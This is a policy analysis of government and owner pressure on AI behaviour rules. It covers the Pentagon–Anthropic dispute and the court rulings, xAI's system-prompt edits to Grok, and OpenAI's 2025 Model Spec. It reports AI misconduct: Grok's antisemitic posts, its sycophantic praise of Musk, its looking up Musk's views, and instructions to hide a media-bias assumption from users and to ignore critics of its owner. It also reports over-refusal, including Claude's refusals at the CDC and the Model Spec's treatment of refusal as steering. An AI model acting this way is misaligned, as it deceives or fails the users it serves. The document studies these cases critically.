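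The order covers models that agencies buy, but it may also affect other users. A vendor that responds through configuration, such as by adding a line to the system prompt of a Pentagon chatbot, can keep the change within the agency. Changing how a model is trained may also alter the answers given to people outside the government, including in other countries, because developers usually train one model and sell it to many customers. The June draft listed training data and fine-tuning among the possible sources of bias, and the current clause still asks for reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model.

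On the public evidence, the government's conditions for its own chatbots are mostly legitimate, though the order's treatment of DEI raises a serious concern. A developer that quietly rewrote its global spec to keep a federal contract would fail on openness, because it hid the change, and on reach, because the change would also apply outside the government. It would fail on reasons too if it could not defend the new rule from its own principles. It could fix most of this by moving the rule to the agency's system prompt and publishing the wording.

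## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Executive Order 14319 lets a vendor keep a disputed instruction if the vendor discloses it. Anthropic had no such option in early 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that it give up two public limits on the military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government imposed penalties that two federal courts have since judged differently.

### The demand and the deadline

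US defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The Claude Gov usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

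That fall the department told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Hegseth's January 2026 memo then made "all lawful uses" a standard term in the department's AI contracts.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", then gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

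### The argument on each side

The Pentagon holds that Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add rules of its own. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, objected to terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit, argued that officials who answer to the president and the public must make decisions about war. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a vendor that can withhold access or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk, even if the vendor intends no sabotage.

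The Pentagon also had a practical objection. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. An officer under attack cannot wait for a vendor's approval, and a military with fifty suppliers, each with its own limits, would struggle to know what its systems could do. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the restrictions would have blocked nothing the department planned to do, and the dispute was only about who decides how the military may use the technology.

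Anthropic agreed that the military makes military decisions. But in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that "lawful" is too weak a limit for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and powerful AI could combine them into a picture of any person's life. This would be lawful because the law has not caught up with the technology. Amodei also argued that today's models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without a human. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, and offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable.

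Parnell and Amodei were partly talking about different things. Parnell rejected surveillance that he considered illegal, while Amodei's example was the legal purchase of data. The department could sincerely reject illegal surveillance and still want the freedom to buy data legally. A contract term about purchased data would have shown whether the two sides disagreed about surveillance itself or only about a vendor's right to restrict it.

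Anthropic can argue that refusing to sell a product for one purpose does not set national policy, since the Pentagon can hire another vendor. Amodei offered to help with the switch. The Pentagon can reply that Congress should close any gap in surveillance law, and that nobody elected Anthropic to do so. The Pentagon's argument is a good reason not to buy Claude, but a much weaker reason to punish Anthropic.

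### The ban and the lawsuits

On February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

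The formal designations followed on March 3, under two laws on risks to government technology. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that no American company had publicly received such a designation before. Michael had written the four-page analysis behind the designations, in which he called Anthropic hostile. On March 4, he emailed Anthropic about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

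Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., challenging one designation in each court. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the designation before her and the wider ban. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another provider (Lin, 2026). On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, its judges weighed a financial risk to one company against judicial interference in the supply of AI during a military conflict.

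| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Harmless error, and no due process violation |
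| Result | Designation and wider ban blocked | Designation upheld |

Both courts could be right about the definitions, because the law in the D.C. case also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive.

Their accounts of the government's motive are much harder to reconcile. Lin relied on Trump's and Hegseth's posts, Michael's complaint about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the timing of the penalties, which came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. majority, found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term it considered essential, not for its advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that a contractor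 must now agree to the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the administration opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions. The request was still pending then. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and from its contractors' defense work. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the broader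 measures, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

### What the dispute asked of Claude's own rules

The Pentagon demanded a change to Anthropic's usage policy, and neither side has described a demand to edit Claude's constitution. Lin called the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could not enforce it technologically or see directly how the department used Claude. An analyst who used Claude Gov for mass surveillance would have broken the agreement, but whether the model refused would have depended on its training, and deleting the restriction would not have changed that training.

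The D.C. Circuit majority saw a closer connection. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably worry that a defense system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) identifies two pieces of evidence behind this concern. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had allegedly said that a possible military operation would violate its terms.

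Both incidents look less serious in the California record. According to the record, Claude refused requests in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial Claude instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had apparently questioned Claude's use in the operation, but Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection.

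The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the D.C. Circuit considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. But each update requires Anthropic to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to install it. Testing would catch many unwanted refusals, although no test can cover every situation in a war.

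If the D.C. ruling stands, it could affect behavior specifications, even though the Pentagon never asked to change them. A developer that publishes a list of tasks its model should refuse might be giving the government evidence that it is a supply-chain risk. The developer could protect itself by training a separate government model or by quietly shortening the list for everyone. The phrase "all lawful uses" is less explicit than the ban on refusals in GSA's first draft clause, because permitting a use does not necessarily require the model to comply.

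### Applying the five tests

Anthropic did not change its terms, but the tests can show whether the change would have been legitimate if the company had given in on February 27.

The demand began as hard bargaining, in which Anthropic could accept the term or lose the contract. By February 24 it had become a threat, because the penalties for refusing went far beyond losing the contract. The D.C. majority's finding on motive doesn't help the government, since it confirms that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a term. The department's best defense is that it was protecting itself from a product that might fail in combat. This could justify removing Claude from weapons systems, but not banning it at agencies with no military role. That defense is also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's threat to force Anthropic to keep supplying the military.

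The Pentagon had authority to choose its vendors, as Lin also accepted. Its authority for the remaining designation depends on the outcome of the rehearing request. But the government conceded in California that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He had threatened something similar on February 24, so part of the threat exceeded his authority even if the D.C. ruling stands.

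Anthropic could not have used its own principles to justify dropping the limits, because it said that doing so would "contradict our deeply held values". A company that sincerely believed elected governments should set such limits could have justified dropping them. One can also ask whether Anthropic's principles justified its earlier concessions. It agreed to give up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations, and in its public statements in February and March it explained much more fully why it kept two than why it could do without the rest.

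The Pentagon's general policy was public, but Hegseth delivered his ultimatum in a meeting, and Amodei disclosed it in his statement two days later. If Anthropic had quietly accepted, the demand would have failed the openness test. It did better on reach, because it covered only the use of Claude by the department and its contractors. But the penalties extended to other agencies and to private business unrelated to the military.

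The Pentagon could therefore legitimately make "all lawful uses" a condition of buying Claude. But if Anthropic had agreed because of the February 24 threats, the change would have been illegitimate in both means and authority.

### The companies that agreed

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised the company's concerns and "would never hold any veto power". Under his January memo, those vendors should have faced the same term. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the ban.

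Amodei criticized OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon in an internal memo that later leaked. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which he called "safety theater". In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), he apologized for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. He added that even OpenAI had later described the deal's announcement as confusing. The memo is poor evidence of what OpenAI accepted, because a competitor wrote it in anger.

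Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements with the Pentagon can usefully be compared by who can make each model refuse. Under a usage policy, the developer can complain of a breach of contract after a customer breaks the policy. Training can make the model refuse, but the customer can test the model first and decline to install it. A filter run by the developer can block a request even if the contract permits it. Anthropic had little control of this last kind over Claude Gov, whose monitoring system only recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see. OpenAI accepted a broader contract, but it may have kept more practical control than Anthropic had if it operates its safety layer and can block lawful requests. It kept less control if the Pentagon can switch that layer off.

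Anthropic's refusal shows that a large AI company could resist the pressure, but doing so put revenue at risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites the company's estimate that the full penalties would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. Lin's March injunction limited the damage, and the government later pointed to Anthropic's growing revenue. No one deciding on February 27 whether to sign could have known that a court would step in.

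Although Anthropic refused, its rivals may not have agreed freely. A smaller company, or one more dependent on federal contracts, might not have survived the same penalties. Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably to deter other AI companies and defense contractors. A company that signed after the ban could see the penalties it might face for refusing. One that accepted the term before February 24 may have feared only losing a sale, or may have agreed with the Pentagon from the start.

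Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The brief shows disagreement among the staff, but not why their employers decided as they did. Drafts from before February 24 would be better evidence of the employers' reasons, as would a rival's conduct after the threat ended. If the full D.C. Circuit struck down the designation and the rival then tried to renegotiate its own terms, fear probably helped to secure its original agreement.

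## Grok's prompt changes and reversals

Court records show in some detail what the Pentagon demanded of Anthropic. No comparable record exists for xAI, because its owner can have the chatbot changed without writing to anyone outside the company. The evidence about Grok comes from xAI's public prompt repository, its statements after each incident, and tests of Grok's answers by reporters and researchers.

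| Date | Change | What came before | What happened next | xAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation | No trigger disclosed | Removed after users found it | An employee acted without approval |
| May 14, 2025 | Give a set response on a political topic | No trigger disclosed | Removed soon after Grok raised "white genocide" in unrelated replies | Someone bypassed review |
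| About July 6, 2025 | Assume media bias; allow "politically incorrect" claims | Musk's complaints in June | Permission removed after antisemitic posts, then restored | Other, outdated instructions caused the posts |
| July 15, 2025 | Answer from "independent analysis" | Reports that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions | xAI also promised to fix the model | The model tried to agree with its maker |
| January 2026 | Limits on sexualized edits of real people | Investigations and national blocks | Further limits in March | Musk blamed the users who made illegal images |

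### Two edits that xAI disowned

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation. Its displayed reasoning referred to an instruction to ignore all sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and pushed the change without approval. According to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Babuschkin also said that the employee "thought it would help" and that Musk was not involved.

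This explanation may well be true, but it is not very reassuring. An employee who thinks it helpful to protect the owner can do so without an order from him. The edit also reached the public before anyone else at xAI stopped it, so the company's review failed regardless of who wrote the line.

The May edit led Grok to answer questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa. When a user asked whether a pitcher's reported pay was accurate, Grok didn't mention baseball and called the genocide claim "highly debated", though it added that South African courts had described the idea as imagined. xAI said only that the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

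Musk was an obvious suspect because he had been promoting the genocide claim. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* discusses the episode alongside the February edit and older questions about whether Musk or his lieutenants had interfered with Grok for political reasons. But xAI never named the person responsible, and no public evidence shows that Musk ordered the change.

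xAI promised two controls: employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review, and the company would publish its prompts on GitHub. Outsiders can partly check the second promise by comparing the published text with Grok's behavior. They cannot check the first, because the repository shows the wording xAI released and not who asked for it or approved it.

### The "politically incorrect" line

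In June 2025 a user on X complained that Grok was too progressive after it said right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier. Several studies support that claim, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. He then asked X users for facts that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to use in training. Czopek found that the replies included claims that secondhand smoke is not real and that Michelle Obama is a man.

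On July 4 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly, and the published prompt changed over the holiday weekend. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) compares the new prompt with the May version, which warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. The July prompt told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. It also said there was "no need to repeat" the assumption about the media "to the user".

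On July 8 Grok posted that people with surnames like "Steinberg" kept turning up in extreme leftist activism. Asked which historical figure could best deal with "anti-white hate", it named Adolf Hitler, and it embraced the name "MechaHitler". xAI took the bot offline that evening and deleted the line permitting politically incorrect claims, but kept the one about media bias. aicentral's *How Grok was Freed* reproduces the repository's record of that edit, which shows seven lines reduced to six.

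### xAI's account of July

xAI apologized late on July 11, in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. An update to code upstream of the bot, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, had brought back a set of deprecated (outdated) instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI tested the instructions by removing some of them and comparing the answers, and blamed three lines. They told Grok that it was not "afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result, xAI said, Grok repeated the extremism it found in a thread instead of refusing to respond.

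Some of this fits the other evidence. A sixteen-hour period starting at 11 p.m. Pacific would end at 6 p.m. Eastern the next day, which is about when Czopek reports that Grok called its earlier posts an "unacceptable error". The mechanism is also plausible, because the remarks about Steinberg followed a post by a troll account using that name.

The published prompts fit the account less well, because Willison found that the line about offending people does not appear anywhere in their history. A coding mistake explains why the three deprecated lines came back, but not why xAI had written them or why users had never seen them.

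The dates also suggest that the deprecated code xAI blamed is at most part of the explanation. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster*, an opinion piece, describes a weekend exchange in which Grok said that Jewish executives dominated the major film studios and that critics linked this to "progressive ideologies". An earlier version of Grok had criticized "antisemitic myths" when asked about the same subject. The upstream update came on Monday night, so it cannot have caused the weekend reply. MS NOW cautions that Grok's answers vary even when the prompt does not, so the exchange does not prove that the new published lines were responsible.

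xAI also deleted a published line that its explanation did not blame, and then brought similar wording back. Grok 4, which xAI released on July 9, already had permission to make well-supported politically incorrect claims while the older bot on X was losing it. The revised prompt in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* asks for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". By the New York Times's chronology, xAI restored the permission to the public bot on July 15, a week after the antisemitic posts.

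If xAI's tests showed that the permission did no harm, deleting it was a precaution and restoring it was reasonable. xAI could have supported this innocent explanation by publishing the tests, with the answers Grok gave when each line was removed, but the statement gave only the conclusion.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

Grok 4 caused trouble within days of its release by searching X for Musk's posts on the conflict between Israel and Palestine. It did this when asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) notes that the search depended on the question's wording. When the user asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok consulted a range of sources and drew up a table of arguments. It also did not look up Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango.

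The news agency AFP ran its own test, which Space Daily published. When AFP asked Grok about the New York mayoral election, it checked the polls, then Musk's posts, and wrote that Zohran Mamdani's proposed $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision". In most cases, though, Grok did not cite Musk.

xAI had published no instruction for Grok to do this. By July 13 it had added a comment to the system prompt saying that taking preferences from its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the underlying model. It added the "independent analysis" line two days later. xAI therefore treated its prompt edit as a patch for behavior the model had learned in training.

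The patch was also narrow, since it barred Grok from basing its answers on Musk's beliefs but not from flattering him. In November 2025, Grok claimed that Musk was fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that xAI appeared to be deleting the posts, while Musk blamed manipulation by users.

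### The New York Times test

The New York Times published the most thorough public test of the 2025 edits that September. Its reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, and repeated them under the system prompts xAI had used between May 16 and July 15. The analysis covered thousands of responses, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025).

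When asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok said with the May 16 prompt that it could not answer "without neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, it said that data suggested the left was associated with more violent incidents. When asked about gender, the July 8 version said there were "potentially infinite" genders, but the July 11 version called that idea "subjective fluff" and said that scientifically there were two.

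By July 11, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. The Decoder says that Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. The Times found that answers to about a third of the questions, most of them on social issues, had moved further left, as quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). So at least 21 answers moved right, about 14 moved left, and at most about six stayed roughly the same. These counts don't measure how far the answers moved.

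The July 11 result also shows the risk of judging an amendment by its most notorious line. According to the Times's chronology, the line permitting politically incorrect claims was not in force that day, but other new instructions were, including one not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". Deleting the notorious line had not returned Grok to its earlier answers.

The reporters also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't have these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is good evidence that the system prompt caused much of the slant, although the fact that answers to social questions moved left suggests that whoever wrote the prompt did not fully control the result.

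Testers can only use the prompts they have. If the reporters relied on xAI's repository, they would have missed the deprecated lines that xAI blamed for the Hitler posts. Sending questions through the API also leaves out the surrounding thread, which the bot on X reads before it replies. The test therefore shows the effect of xAI's published wording better than it shows what users saw on July 8.

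### What a prompt edit can and cannot move

Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how a chatbot responds. The sentence may also affect responses its writer didn't have in mind. The May edit concerned one political topic, which then appeared in Grok's answers about baseball.

Grok's answers also depend on what it learned in training, which can limit the effect of the system prompt. According to TechCentral, when the commentator Jordan Peterson complained about Grok's "woke" answers, Musk replied that xAI had trained it on the internet, which was "overrun with woke nonsense". If he was right about the cause, instructions added later could hide the tendency on some questions but not others, which is roughly what the Times found.

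A single screenshot of a Grok answer is weak evidence that xAI changed anything, because the phrasing of a question can matter as much as the prompt. In early 2026 Musk praised a new version, Grok 4.20, because it answered "no" when asked whether America is on stolen land. Dagens' *Elon Musk boasts Grok denies US was built on stolen land* reports that Grok, asked separately about the same issue, said that many historians and legal scholars describe the acquisition of much of that land as theft, coercion or treaty violation.

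Grok's results also depend on what a test measures. Grok 4 did well in Anthropic's paired-prompt evaluation, which compared the help it gave each side. The Times instead examined Grok's own answers to survey questions.

*Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of methods for detecting ideological bias, used xAI's deployed Grok 4 prompt as the "neutral" baseline for an experiment. That baseline is sensible for detecting later changes. However, the prompt already included xAI's instruction to trust Grok's "own knowledge and values", so "neutral" here can only mean that the researchers had not altered it.

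Other researchers have audited Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 and generated with Grok. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used four models, including Grok, to rate the neutrality of articles about members of government. Grokipedia was biased in favor of most politicians, especially those on the economic right, and was less favorable to those with socially liberal views. The researchers do not claim that their measure of bias is absolute.

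*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) begins by comparing two versions of a sentence about Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signing a law against most abortions. Grokipedia introduces him as a "longstanding pro-life advocate", and Wikipedia reports the signing without that phrase. A program that classifies political text put the probability that the writer supported conservatives close to 100% for Grokipedia's version and close to 0% for Wikipedia's. These probabilities don't measure how large the slant is, and some readers would find the phrase merely informative.

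Grokipedia's articles can outlast the instructions that produced them. xAI can restore an old system prompt in a minute, but that does not rewrite the site's roughly 885,000 articles. AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, and user edits have gone unreviewed since around April.

### Sexualized images and the limits of January 2026

The next major change concerned images. Cases of users asking Grok to undress women in photographs began to surface in May 2025. By late December, requests such as "put her in a bikini" had become a trend on X, and Grok posted the results publicly, where they spread within days. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts it reviewed, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a statistical model to estimate just over three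 million sexualized images of men, women and children.

The images drew a broader response from governments than any of Grok's political answers had. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia did so the next day. India and several US authorities also began inquiries, and California's attorney general announced his on January 14.

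xAI tightened the rules in stages. On January 9 it stopped the Grok account on X from posting images for people who were not paying subscribers. On January 14 it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people on X to show them in revealing clothing. Some paying users, and people using Grok's separate app and website, could still make such images. In March xAI limited its Imagine feature to paying subscribers on the app and website too, but people were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes in June.

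The evidence that outside pressure caused a change is stronger here than for most of the 2025 edits, because the government blocks, the company's changes and the lifting of the blocks all happened in public, in that order. The Philippines blocked Grok on January 16 and lifted the ban five days later, after xAI had committed to removing specific tools. Malaysia restored access on January 23, after X said it had added safety measures.

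Musk's attitude makes a purely internal explanation less convincing. Masnick and Bode recount that Musk asked Grok to put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini and replied "perfect". As more reports about children appeared, he warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. He also accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor.

These changes are harder to examine than an edit to a political instruction because xAI can restrict who may use a feature or add a filter without changing the system prompt. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) had already described a "more robust input filter model" in November, along with tests that xAI ran using the production system prompt. An outsider couldn't tell from the filter or the test results what the image tool allowed in January, and would have to try the tool to find out.

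xAI released several more versions of Grok in 2026, and its marketing became more openly political. In Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, a company spokesperson calls Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence". Asked for a yes or no on whether Trump was right to authorize a strike on Iran, Grok said yes, ChatGPT said no, and Claude and Gemini declined to choose. Musk and other users had picked these examples to advertise Grok, and none of them identifies an amendment. Training, the system prompt or the wording of the question could each explain them.

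### Separating the pressures

Musk's public complaints are most clearly connected to the edits of mid-2025. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". WBUR (2025) reports that the new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns. When he objected to Grok's answer about political violence, he also promised a change and got an answer closer to his opinion.

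This is good evidence that Musk influenced the outcome, but it does not show how. He might have told an engineer what to write, or staff might have read his posts and drafted something they expected him to like. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted at the time that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes. How he exerted influence matters because an owner is a borderline case of an outsider, and his influence counts as outside pressure only if he bypasses the company's procedure. xAI had promised a review procedure in May, but nobody outside the company knows whether the July lines went through it.

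Public outrage mostly produced reversals. xAI removed the February instruction after users found it, and made quick corrections in response to the reaction to the May and July posts. It added the "independent analysis" line after criticism from users and reporters. But outrage had little lasting effect on the prompt's political direction, since xAI restored the "politically incorrect" permission once the worst of the criticism had passed.

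Governments had less visible influence on the political rules than on the images. In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered a block on Grok content after the bot insulted President Erdoğan, and a Polish minister asked the European Union to investigate the bot's abuse of Polish politicians. Both actions came after xAI had taken the bot offline, so neither can explain that decision. The US government's response as a customer was mixed. A contract to give General Services Administration employees access to Grok fell through after the Hitler posts, but less than a week after the posts, xAI announced new government contracts, including one with the Defense Department.

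There is no good evidence that advertisers caused any of these changes. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*, written for the advertising trade, covers xAI's July 15 statement without mentioning a complaint from an advertiser. Advertisers may have objected privately, but the fact that X sells advertising doesn't show that they forced the correction.

### Applying the five tests

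The July 6 change and its removal two days later make a useful pair because they concern the same line.

Musk owns xAI, so a public complaint from him is close to an instruction, and he did not need to threaten anyone to get the change. It is not known whether the usual reviewers approved the wording. If they did, the change was ordinary management, but if they did not, it was a command that bypassed them, and whether Musk had the authority to make it depends on that. An owner can decide what kind of product to sell, and Musk openly wanted a chatbot less liberal than its rivals. But after May, xAI had told users that nobody could change the prompt without review, and users were entitled to rely on that.

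One July instruction allowed Grok to make well-supported claims even if they offend people. xAI could defend it to someone who had never heard of Musk's complaints, because a truth-seeking chatbot should not hide a fact just because it is offensive. The other instruction, to assume that media viewpoints are biased, is harder to defend. Some are biased, but a truth-seeking chatbot would check each one. The complaint that prompted the edits was also about an answer that several studies supported, which makes it doubtful that accuracy was the aim.

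xAI did publish both instructions, and Musk announced that users would notice a difference, so the change was much more open than the one in February. Yet the prompt told Grok that it did not need to mention its assumption about the media to users. If Grok left it out, someone reading an answer on X would have had to visit GitHub to learn of it. Reach raises no separate problem, because the owner of a product may change it for all its users, even if the effect on public debate is large.

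The permission by itself was legitimate if it passed xAI's review, but tainted if Musk or an engineer bypassed that review. Either way, the assumption about the media fails the criterion of reasons and partly fails the criterion of openness.

xAI's removal of the permission does well on means and authority. Critics persuaded the company by showing it what Grok had written, and nobody needs authority to criticize a chatbot that praises Hitler. The removal's reach was also appropriate, because Grok had posted to everyone on X. xAI could easily have justified the removal to any user as a precaution while it investigated.

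But xAI restored the permission within about a week, when the outrage had faded. It added a stricter demand for evidence and left users to discover this from the repository. The removal therefore fails the second half of the reasons test, which is whether the company would keep the change without the pressure. xAI was partly open about the episode. It apologized and quoted the instructions it blamed, but it did not explain why those instructions had never appeared in its published history, or why it had deleted a different line.

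Reversing an improper change can restore legitimacy, even when critics demanded the reversal. Going back to the earlier text ends the harm, and open criticism is one of the few checks users have on a private company. The February case comes close to such a reversal. xAI removed an instruction it could not defend, said the instruction contradicted the company's values and explained how the change had happened.

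Restoring the old wording fixes only part of what went wrong. It does not address how an employee was able to edit the prompt to shield the owner from criticism, or how somebody was able to edit it in the middle of the night three months later. Users would have better reason to accept the next change if xAI published who had approved it, even if only by job title, and which tests it had run before release. The same record would show whether a reversal had been reviewed or was another hurried edit, even if made for a better reason.

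## OpenAI's 2025 changes on controversial topics

xAI changed Grok's political answers with a few hurried lines. OpenAI made its best-known change on political topics in a 187-page document, which it announced, explained and put in the public domain. On February 12, 2025, 23 days after Donald Trump returned to office, the company published a new edition of its Model Spec that embraced "intellectual freedom". Some observers suspected that OpenAI was trying to please the new president. The wording is easy to check, but OpenAI's motive is not.

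### The 2024 and 2025 texts compared

The phrase "intellectual freedom" does not appear in the rules of OpenAI's first draft, from May 2024, but much of the idea does.

| Subject | May 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivity | A default: neutral language, the best case for each significant view, more attention to well-supported ones | Still a default, with separate guidance for factual, personal and moral questions |
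| Agenda | No personal opinions, and no agenda to change the user's perspective | Never steer the user toward an agenda of the model's own |
| Range of views | Generally argue from any point of an opinion spectrum on request | Explore any topic from any perspective; no idea "inherently off limits" |
| Grounds for refusing | A list of key rules, not meant to be exhaustive | A list meant to cover every reason to refuse |
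| OpenAI's own interest | "Reflect well on OpenAI" | Maintain OpenAI's "license to operate" |

In 2024 OpenAI was already telling its models to keep refusals to a sentence and never to be preachy. Six months before that year's presidential election, it also wrote that its objectivity principle would be the "most contentious and challenging to implement", because people disagree about what is objective and true (quoted in Virtualization Review, 2024).

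The 2025 edition added a reason not to stay silent on controversial topics. Its clause on agendas, which OpenAI (2025) kept unchanged in the October edition, lists ways a model might steer a user, including concealing relevant facts, leaving out certain viewpoints and "refusal to engage with controversial topics". A model that declined to discuss abortion was being unhelpful under the 2024 draft, but under the new clause it might also be steering the user toward a conclusion, so refusing was no longer the obviously safe choice.

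The complete list of grounds for refusal probably mattered as much. If a list of rules is open-ended, the people who train a model can treat any awkward political question as one more thing to avoid. Once OpenAI said its list was meant to be complete, a refusal on any other grounds was a fault.

OpenAI also added a rule against lying. The rule, quoted in The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral*, covers "deliberately withholding information" that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth.

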